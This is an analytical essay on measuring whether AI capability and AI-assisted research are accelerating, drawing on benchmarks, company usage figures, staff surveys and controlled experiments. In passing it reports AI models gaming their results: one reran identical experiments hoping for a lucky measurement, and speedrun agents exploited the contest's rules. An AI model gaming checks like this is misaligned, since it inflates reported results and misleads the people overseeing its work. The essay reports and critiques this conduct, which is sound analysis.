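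One commenter argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units. Lewis had made a similar point, but it doesn't establish which unit to use for capability. Another commenter pointed out that early thermometers also disagreed except at the points where their makers had forced them to match. Engineers deal with this problem by checking which measurements predict the outcomes they need. By that standard, a scale for testing self-improvement should predict how much a model helps with research, whether or not its units are "true".

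Lewis's argument is a strong objection to saying that AI capability is accelerating without naming a measure, but a weaker one to claims about a specific measure. For example, whether the doubling time of METR's time horizon fell in 2024 is a factual question, even if nobody knows how much more capable a model with twice the horizon is.

### The same break on several measures

If measures built in different ways all show a speed-up at the same time, a quirk in one of them is a less likely explanation. The ECI, METR's time horizon and Epoch's mathematics index all show a speed-up around 2024. The scores in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also explain 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, but this is little evidence that the two measures would agree about when progress sped up, because any two measures that rise over time will be correlated.

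Lewis offers an explanation that could apply to all three. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. He estimates that their slopes are on average 1.5 times as steep as those of older benchmarks. As these tests entered the ECI, the index may have come to measure reasoning more and other abilities less, which would make reasoning models look like a bigger advance than they were.

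METR's tasks may have a similar break between short and long ones. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. The time horizon began to rise faster at about the time models mastered the short ones. A longer project can require many steps in a row, which magnifies small improvements. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. Progress could therefore look faster on the longer tasks even if models kept improving at the same rate.

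This explanation is plausible but unproven, as Lewis acknowledges. The ECI formula already allows for benchmarks with different slopes, so steeper new tests need not distort it. Lewis did not refit the index on only older or only newer benchmarks, because with so little data even a real break might disappear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a related check, in which nearly all of 100 random selections of benchmarks gave a rate between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. This supports the estimate of the average pace of progress, but a random selection would still contain more reasoning tests in later years, so the check does not rule out Lewis's explanation of the break.

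### Why WeirdML shows no speed-up

WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code, was the only one of Epoch AI's four measures to show no speed-up. Epoch suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on such conditions. On this view, the speed-up was real but limited to the kinds of work that companies trained models to do.

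Lewis's explanation also fits. WeirdML is a single benchmark, so its trend can't contain a false break caused by joining old and new tests. A single mathematics test covering 2023 to 2026 would help decide between the two explanations. Epoch's explanation predicts that progress on that test would speed up, because companies trained heavily on mathematics, while Lewis's predicts little or no speed-up.

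The third possibility is that WeirdML sped up and Epoch couldn't detect it, because the data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared. Suppose five models appear at equal intervals over a year, and each score is typically off by 2 points. The standard error of the slope is then about 2.5 points a year, so if the true rate were 7, the estimate could easily fall between 2 and 12. If the rate later doubled to 14, the estimated speed-up might be sevenfold or almost nothing. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence against a general speed-up, but it is a good reason not to assume one occurred.

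### Training for the test

Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both work best when a program can check the answer. Companies can therefore raise benchmark scores faster than they improve models at other work, even without cheating.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checked whether companies had inflated their scores by tuning models to benchmarks or reporting results selectively. It compared nine benchmarks on which major AI companies had published scores with ten on which they had not, all created in 2024 or later. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, which equals between two and three months of progress at the average rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the difference could be due to chance. The test is also crude, because it counts a benchmark as a target if any of eight companies ever reported a score on it.

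A constant advantage on popular tests would raise scores without changing the slope. Progress would falsely appear to accelerate only if companies targeted benchmarks more and more heavily. The growth of reinforcement learning after 2024 makes that possible, but the comparison measures only the average gap, so it doesn't test for this.

### When models outgrow the tests

How long a benchmark remains useful depends on its slope, α. Under the ECI formula, a score rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4/α ECI points, which is about 55 points for WeirdML and 21 for ARC-AGI. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, WeirdML remains useful for nearly four years and ARC-AGI for a year and a half. Scores flatten near the top of the range, so a real acceleration can look like a slowdown there.

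METR's January 2026 update raised the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But when METR tested Claude Mythos Preview that spring, The Decoder noted that only five of its 228 tasks lasted 16 hours or more. If a model had an even chance of completing each of those five, it would complete at least four of them 19% of the time, so tasks at the limit of its ability could easily seem well within it.

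METR's time horizon estimate was already very uncertain for Claude Opus 4.6. Timothy B. Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

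The same tasks can measure more capable models if the required success rate is higher. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argued that METR's tasks were still hard enough to measure Mythos Preview at 80% success, and even more so at 95%. A higher threshold also suits work that needs to be reliable. But METR calculates the 50% and 80% horizons from the same fitted curve, so they share some of its flaws. Lewis found that if Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded on every short task it failed, its 50% horizon would have been about a quarter shorter. The extra successes would have made the fitted curve steeper, so it would have crossed 50% at a shorter task length even though the model had done better.

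METR has since added longer tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used them to test newer models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. That is only slightly faster than the earlier four months, and the change of tasks could account for the difference, so it is not clear evidence of a second speed-up.

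### Hours and dollars as units

Hours and dollars mean something outside the test and have a true zero, which removes some arbitrary choices. Analysts still have to specify whether they mean absolute or percentage growth, and choose which people to compare the model with. If METR's human testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would be unchanged. If they were slow mainly on the long tasks, the measured doubling time would be too short.

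The definition of a model's horizon can matter even more than the choice of human testers. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a post on LessWrong, defines it as the task length at which the model's success rate equals that of METR's human testers. This gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. When the author assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon fell to 35.9 minutes. The author concluded that the measure needs better human baselines.

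METR proposes a measure based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve equal improvements. Suppose a person improves a program by 1% for every $2,500 spent. An agent achieves the first 1% for $500 but reaches only 1.2% after spending a total of $3,000. The person would also reach 1.2% for $3,000, so that is the agent's expenditure horizon. The agent is the better buy below that budget and the worse buy above it.

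The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, on each 1% improvement. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. The test measures something close to what the causal claim is about, but it covers only one project, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

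Lewis thinks broader economic figures are the least bad summary of AI progress, because people care about them directly. But they measure capability only indirectly, since revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers adopt a product. One commenter on his post noted that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would match the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

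### Tasks that are hard to grade

METR's original tasks have clear goals that a program can score, and they differ from most jobs in other ways that probably favour AI. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, lists several that METR acknowledged: no other agents take part, resources are rarely limited, and mistakes have severe consequences in few tasks. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers. That conclusion is too strong for work that resembles the tasks, as some AI research does, but it is a reasonable caution about other jobs.

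Results vary widely between fields. In a note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) reported that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. That gap amounts to about five to six and a half doublings, or roughly two years of progress at one doubling every four months. A fixed gap would not affect the doubling time, so the gap would matter for acceleration only if it were growing or shrinking.

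Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between the task lengths benchmarks predict AI can handle and those it handles in real work is growing. Using data that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's work in 2026, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths predicted from the ECI were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because experts who know a project can be up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, but even a tenfold difference would leave predictions three or four times too long.

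Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If that continued, progress on benchmarks would overstate progress in AI research. But four months is short, and the tasks were not fixed. Researchers may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

A change in the mix of tasks can raise the overall success rate of AI agents even if the models don't improve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models. If one-fifth of a company's tasks were monitoring and four-fifths were writing such code, the overall success rate would be 36%. If the proportions were reversed, it would be 68%.

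Whether performance improved more on longer tasks also depends on the scale. Between March and October, OpenAI's estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The gains are almost equal in percentage points (23 and 22), but proportionally, the success rate doubled on the shorter tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 on the longer ones.

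METR's November update included work that requires judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace has the same limitation, since it applies to tasks that are easy to measure, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

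We can learn as little about the rate of progress from a score of zero as from a perfect score. Models could be improving quickly at designing tests and still produce nothing that METR's staff would use. To measure the pace, METR would need to use graded scores that distinguish a poor design from a nearly useful one, and repeat the exercise with later models.

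## Company records of AI use and research output

Faster research raises benchmark scores only once it has produced a better model, so METR (2026) treats them as a lagging measure. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the work that precedes a new model, such as how much code their staff produce and how long their AI agents run. AI clearly does a large share of the daily work at both companies, but how much this has sped up research is much less clear, because the figures mostly measure activity or opinion.

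### Anthropic's code

In its June 2026 essay, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 80% figure covers only lines that reached production. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code.

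Anthropic gave newer figures in October, when it filed to go public. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September. Average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

If the two multiples measure the same thing, code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. The pace of the public frontier at most roughly doubled over the same period. Part of the jump may come from differing definitions, since the first figure describes the typical engineer's merged code and the second is an average, which a few very heavy users can raise. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" or disclose how much of Claude's code reaches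 production without human edits. Anthropic also acknowledges that several of its internal metrics lack third-party verification.

The volume and share figures look odd when combined. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024. At 8 times the volume with an 80% share for Claude, the engineer merges 800 lines, of which 160 are not Claude's. At 45 times the volume with a 90% share, the engineer merges 4,500 lines, of which 450 are not Claude's. Engineers who spend their days directing Claude probably don't type 4.5 times as much as they did without it. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated code and some of Claude's lines that its system fails to attribute. Much of the counted code therefore took people almost no effort to produce.

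Counting lines of code can also overstate progress. If Claude writes 60 lines to fix a problem that an engineer would have fixed in 20, output triples but the product is no better. Anthropic calls the 8-fold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The volume of code has also risen sharply outside Anthropic. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about one billion saved changes in 2025 and was on course for 14 billion in 2026, but software has surely not improved 14 times as fast.

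### Agent time and experiments at OpenAI

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, and eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the total includes parallel agents and their subagents. A researcher who runs four agents for a little over six hours each reaches 3.1, whether or not they find anything useful.

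*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day, but the figure measures running time rather than results. Running time could also understate what agents contribute, because they often finish a task several times faster than a person would. A new model that did the same jobs in half the time would halve the figure.

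Spending on agents has also grown quickly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Willison noted that the median was about $150 to $165 in June and early July, and guessed that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Some of the increase may reflect a higher price per unit of text rather than more work.

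In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. If a company triples its computing power and each experiment uses as much as before, the same researchers can run three times as many experiments without any help from AI.

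Experiments also differ in value. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic described a session in which a user asked the model to make some code run faster. After it had finished optimising, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code in search of a lucky measurement. A simple count would include them all. OpenAI's August record came soon after the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks for safety reasons, so the number of experiments can reach a record around the time that an essential part of model development stops.

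Success rates are a more relevant measure. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge tasks with a clear outcome and found that success rates generally rose between January and July across several task-length groups. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

Anthropic also publishes success rates, and reported 76% on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. It counts a session as a success only if the user made no corrections, which is stricter than OpenAI's rule. Anthropic also sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI sorts them by length, and each company uses its own AI to judge the results, so readers cannot tell from these rates which company has the better agents.

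### Growth in computing power

AI agents use computing power that a company could otherwise use for experiments or training. According to Business Standard, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at customer prices, passed the company's monthly spending on staff (excluding pay in shares) in April 2026. The value of that use grew more than 250-fold between January and September.

Whether AI progress is sustaining itself depends partly on where this computing power comes from. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million a month on researchers, adds $10 million a month of AI agents, and doubles its output. Hiring twice as many researchers might have had the same effect. AI has still helped, particularly if good researchers are scarce, but the laboratory paid for the gain with a new outside input. To show that the feedback was strengthening, it would need to report how much research it got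 from a fixed amount of computing power and staff.

Anthropic's headcount also grew, from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, according to Infobae. The code figures are per engineer, so hiring alone does not explain them. But any faster progress in Anthropic's models over that period reflects both a much larger staff and better tools.

### How much faster staff think they work

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. In a 2025 survey by Anthropic, employees had put their productivity gain at 50%, and users of the company's best internal model later put theirs at about 12-fold, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

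METR (2026) got lower estimates from people mostly outside the leading companies. Between February and April 2026 it surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 48 founders and managers. It found them through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and it paid about 70% of the participants. It excluded another 10 responses because they contained inconsistent or impossible answers.

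The survey asked about speed and value separately. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, and the median answer was 3 times as long. For value, it asked three questions about how much more useful work people produced with AI. One was how many copies of the respondent, without AI, their team would need as a replacement. The median answers to the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2.

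METR's website example shows why the answers differ. Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Measured by speed, the week's work is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as fast. But the academic would never have spent three weeks on the site. If the site is worth no more than what they would otherwise have done with that half-day, AI has added nothing to the value of the week's work.

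METR suspects Anthropic's staff surveys pick up some of this effect. Anthropic tried to avoid it in the March poll by asking about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless. But it thinks many respondents may have overlooked such subtleties, and that the true gain was somewhat below fourfold.

People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, even when the question is clear. In METR's trial with developers in early 2025, participants overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the 2026 survey. METR could inspect public work from two of the seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain.

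The survey's range of 1.4 to 2 is therefore probably too high for the people who answered, especially since enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. It could still be too low for Anthropic's researchers, who have better models and far more computing power. Respondents also thought the gain was growing. They recalled a factor of 1.3 for March 2025, estimated 2 for March 2026 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The increase they expected from 2026 to 2027 is proportionally smaller than the one they reported from 2025 to 2026.

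### Work that AI does not speed up

Even an accurate figure for coding would overstate the effect on a whole project. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 of them ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6, but the other 40 remain, so the project takes 46 hours and is finished about 2.2 times as fast. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

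S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. The table gives the overall speed-up for different values.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI makes it 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When AI speeds up part of a project, the rest soon takes most of the time. In the 100-hour project, the rest goes from 40% of the total time to 87%. Better coding agents then make little difference, since even instant coding would only raise the overall speed-up from 2.2 to 2.5 times.

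Code output can grow much more than productivity because writing code is only part of an engineer's work. Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the week writing code, and AI makes that part 8 times faster. Overall, the engineer works faster by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.05), or about 1.5. The engineer will probably then spend more of the week producing code, because it takes less time to write, and the volume of code will grow even more relative to the useful work.

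Both companies describe bottlenecks of this kind. At Anthropic, people now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it, and they have more new ideas and tools than they can pursue. Claude has taken over some of the reviewing. Anthropic estimates that if Claude had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. At OpenAI, very little of what agents write is high-level planning, and people still decide which results to pursue. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate. It also expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

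By the same arithmetic, a company could gain much more if AI learned to review code and choose experiments. If AI makes its share of the work ten times faster, raising that share from 60% to 95% increases the overall speed-up from 2.2 times to 6.9 times. Records of which tasks still need people are therefore more useful for forecasting than the volume of code.

### From productivity to progress

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor, though estimates of the difference vary. In the system card, Anthropic estimated that a roughly fourfold productivity gain made overall progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace would take a gain roughly ten times as large, or about 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.3.

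Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a different conversion, in which the speed of research is

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is how many times faster researchers work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Redwood attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to this research and the rest to larger training runs. With no extra computing power, making researchers 4 times faster speeds up research by a factor of 2.15, and overall progress by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. The table applies the same formula to the other estimates and rounds the results to the nearest 0.05.

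| Estimate of how much AI helps | Productivity | Overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, lowest median | 1.4 | 1.15 |
| Redwood's estimate for Anthropic | 1.55 | 1.2 |
| METR's survey, highest median | 2 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic's poll | 4 | 1.75 |

The exponents are uncertain. Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would turn a fourfold gain into an overall speed-up of 1.3 or 2.1.

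The larger dispute is over what "4 times as productive" means. Redwood takes it to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if its staff did everything, including thinking and meetings, 4 times faster without AI. Redwood doubts that AI helps that much, and if convinced otherwise would cut its median forecast for the time until coding is automated from four years to about 1.3. The poll may have measured something weaker, such as how much longer people's current tasks would take without AI. In another small Anthropic survey, only 1 of 18 participants thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, which suggests a more limited model.

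Anthropic also looked for a speed-up in results, using its own version of the ECI built on internal benchmarks. It found that its models improved 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period leading up to Mythos Preview as they had earlier, depending on where it put the breakpoint between the two periods. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify and concluded that they had not had significant help from AI. The public cannot check this conclusion, because Anthropic called the details research-sensitive and gave more of them only to external reviewers.

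Some staff had initially credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries of its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These investigations are better evidence about research than the code figures, because Anthropic was checking who produced a particular advance. But they cover only the model's first weeks of use.

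Anthropic also argued that any acceleration up to Mythos Preview would be due to earlier models, so that acceleration could not show how much the new model would help. Redwood objected that if weaker models had already sped up research a lot, a stronger one should speed it up even more.

### The companies' case for a real speed-up

The timing of the rise in code is Anthropic's best evidence that Claude caused it. Code per engineer began to rise when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster once Claude could work alone for longer. Staff had little reason to pad their code, because Anthropic does not reward them for the number of lines they write.

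Anthropic also reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That estimate probably overstates the work's value, because Anthropic lists this among the jobs that nobody would have done without AI. The fall in errors is a result, so it is more convincing evidence of useful work than the number of fixes.

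Anthropic argues that Claude can speed up research even if only people can choose good problems to work on. The company says that great new ideas are rare, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If people mainly set directions and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct far more work. This is a good argument that AI makes research faster, but it does not show that the gains will compound, since useful improvements may also get harder to find.

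Researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for technical help less often. Posts in one of the main support channels have declined, apparently without moving to another channel run by people. Attendance has fallen at several teams' help sessions, and one team has stopped holding them to work on other improvements. More computing power would not obviously reduce requests for help, so the decline is fairly good evidence that agents are saving researchers' time. OpenAI concludes that agents are meaningfully accelerating research, but it expects the overall pace to rise less than its individual metrics.

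Both companies also have a commercial interest in high figures. OpenAI has repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays when arguing that customers can benefit from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, says the core of Anthropic's business plan is using Claude to build its successors. In the filing, Anthropic told investors that internal use of Claude was "continuously accelerating our pace of development".

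Anthropic had a reason to favour a low estimate in the system card, which assessed whether the model had crossed a safety threshold for automated research. Its test of dramatic acceleration was a doubling of the pace of progress. Both this incentive and the commercial one matter when comparing the two documents.

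## Controlled experiments on AI-assisted research

A randomised trial can show how fast the same people would have worked without AI, which company records can't, because it randomly assigns which work is done with AI. METR ran one with software developers in early 2025, but found it hard to repeat once AI tools had improved. Most later experiments have given research tasks to AI and compared its results with people's. In these experiments, the best models match or beat experts at raising a score that somebody else has defined, but they have done badly when they had to work out for themselves what would answer the question.

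### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When developers could use AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

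The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%. Staff surveys can therefore be wrong even about whether AI speeds up work or slows it down.

The slowdown is weak evidence about AI research in 2026. The participants were experts working in code they already knew well, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then. METR also measured how long they took on software tasks, not how much they discovered.

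METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up meaningfully, but that the method has become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and doesn't affect the other five, so the average falls by a third, to 40 minutes. If the developer withholds from the experiment three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the average for the remaining seven is 49 minutes, and the measured saving is only 19%.

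Developers also began to run several AI agents at once. If three tasks would each take an hour without AI, a developer who runs them together and finishes them all in 90 minutes has worked twice as fast. But a study that times each task from start to finish would record 90 minutes for each, a 50% slowdown.

Both problems get worse as AI gets more useful, since fewer people will give it up and more will run agents in parallel. A series of such trials could therefore miss an acceleration. METR has looked for alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

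### Speeding up code

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. People set the goal and the correctness checks in advance. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

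Every model starts from the same code, so their speed-ups can be compared fairly. But the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Specialists have already spent years working on a company's own training code.

METR's experiment on the NanoGPT speedrun shows how much agents' gains depend on the starting point. Contestants had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to 85.56 seconds in March 2026, and METR's agents started from there. Each agent had five days and 32 graphics processors (GPUs). The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1.5% faster.

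Training times vary from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of changes will find some that look good by luck. METR did at least 40 reruns of every solution reported as an improvement, and the apparent gains of the two oldest models vanished. It also asked the contest's maintainer to review the changes made by the two best models. The maintainer would have accepted about 70% of them, but the accepted changes accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

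The maintainer called most of the agents' work "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely by recombining a few settings. Some changes exploited the contest's rules, for example by stopping training the moment the model first reached the target score. But the maintainer praised GPT-5.5 for a faster way of loading data, which it had found by studying the timings of its own training runs.

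These gains are small, but people have also put little effort into the contest. They cut the training time by 57% between January 2025 and April 2026, or about 5.5% a month. The acceptable part of Opus 4.8's improvement was roughly 0.9% over a five-day run, which matches the human rate. METR estimates that all contestants together spent about 1,650 hours in two years, or 16 hours a week, so the agent kept pace for five days with the equivalent of one part-time researcher.

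Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon of $3,300 depends heavily on METR's rough estimate that people need $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement. The horizon would be $120 if they need $1,000, and $14,400 if they need $10,000. METR's agents may also have had a harder task than the first contestants, because the agents started from code that AI had already contributed to. In an earlier note on the contest, METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to AI agents.

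### Choosing the next step

Speeding up code takes both programming skill and judgement about what to try. Anthropic tested the judgement separately, using sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's was better.

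Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The difference is about twice its standard error if the two results are independent, so the improvement is probably real. But Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was wrong. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

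If those rates held for research in general, Mythos Preview's suggestion would usually be better than the researcher's own only if researchers chose the wrong direction more than two-thirds of the time. The model could still be useful as a second opinion if researchers can recognize and ignore its bad suggestions, which the test does not measure.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested judgement over whole projects and measured it against actual results. They wrote eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data to train a language model. In each task, the model under test, called the Researcher, designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the Coder, writes and runs the code. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so better programming by newer models can't explain their higher scores.

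Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to play the Researcher under the same conditions. At least two experts attempted each task, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful GPU, and 120 hours in total. The best human attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

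The main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needs to reach a score / computing time the model needs to reach it.

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the lower of the two final scores. If an expert finishes at that score after 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically take about 17 hours to reach an expert's final score after 40. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

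The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. But the models' final scores, relative to the experts' scores, doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant change of pace.

The two measures could give different results because improvements get harder to find as a project goes on. For example, an expert might reach half of their final score after 4 hours, 80% after 10 hours and the full score after 40.

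| Model's final score, as a share of the expert's | Hours the expert needed to reach it | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 0.1 |
| 80% | 10 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 40 | 1 |

Going from 50% to 80% raises the model's final score by a factor of 1.6 and its multiplier by a factor of 2.5. Going from 80% to 100% raises the score by a factor of only 1.25 but quadruples the multiplier. A model that improves steadily by one measure can therefore seem to accelerate by the other as it approaches the expert's level. Jaffe and Sherburn reduce this problem by comparing older models with other models instead of directly with people, but they don't eliminate it, because a model's progress within a project also slows down.

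The more useful measure depends on what limits a company. Reaching the same result in half the time helps a lot if the company is short of computing power for experiments, but the final score is more relevant if it needs results that its researchers could not get at all.

TasteVal also gives some evidence on originality. An AI classifier sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by how original their methods were, and found none with a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined known methods and 8% modified a known method. Forty hours of computing on a small problem may not require a new method, so the test can't show whether people are better than models at inventing them.

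The experts did handle noise better than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. The strongest of the experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

Real model development is messier than these tasks, where scoring takes under ten minutes and the Researcher knows exactly what the score measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the lower figure may overstate the model's disadvantage because the experts in the comparison had known the rule. Still, the result suggests that part of the models' success comes from having a clear target.

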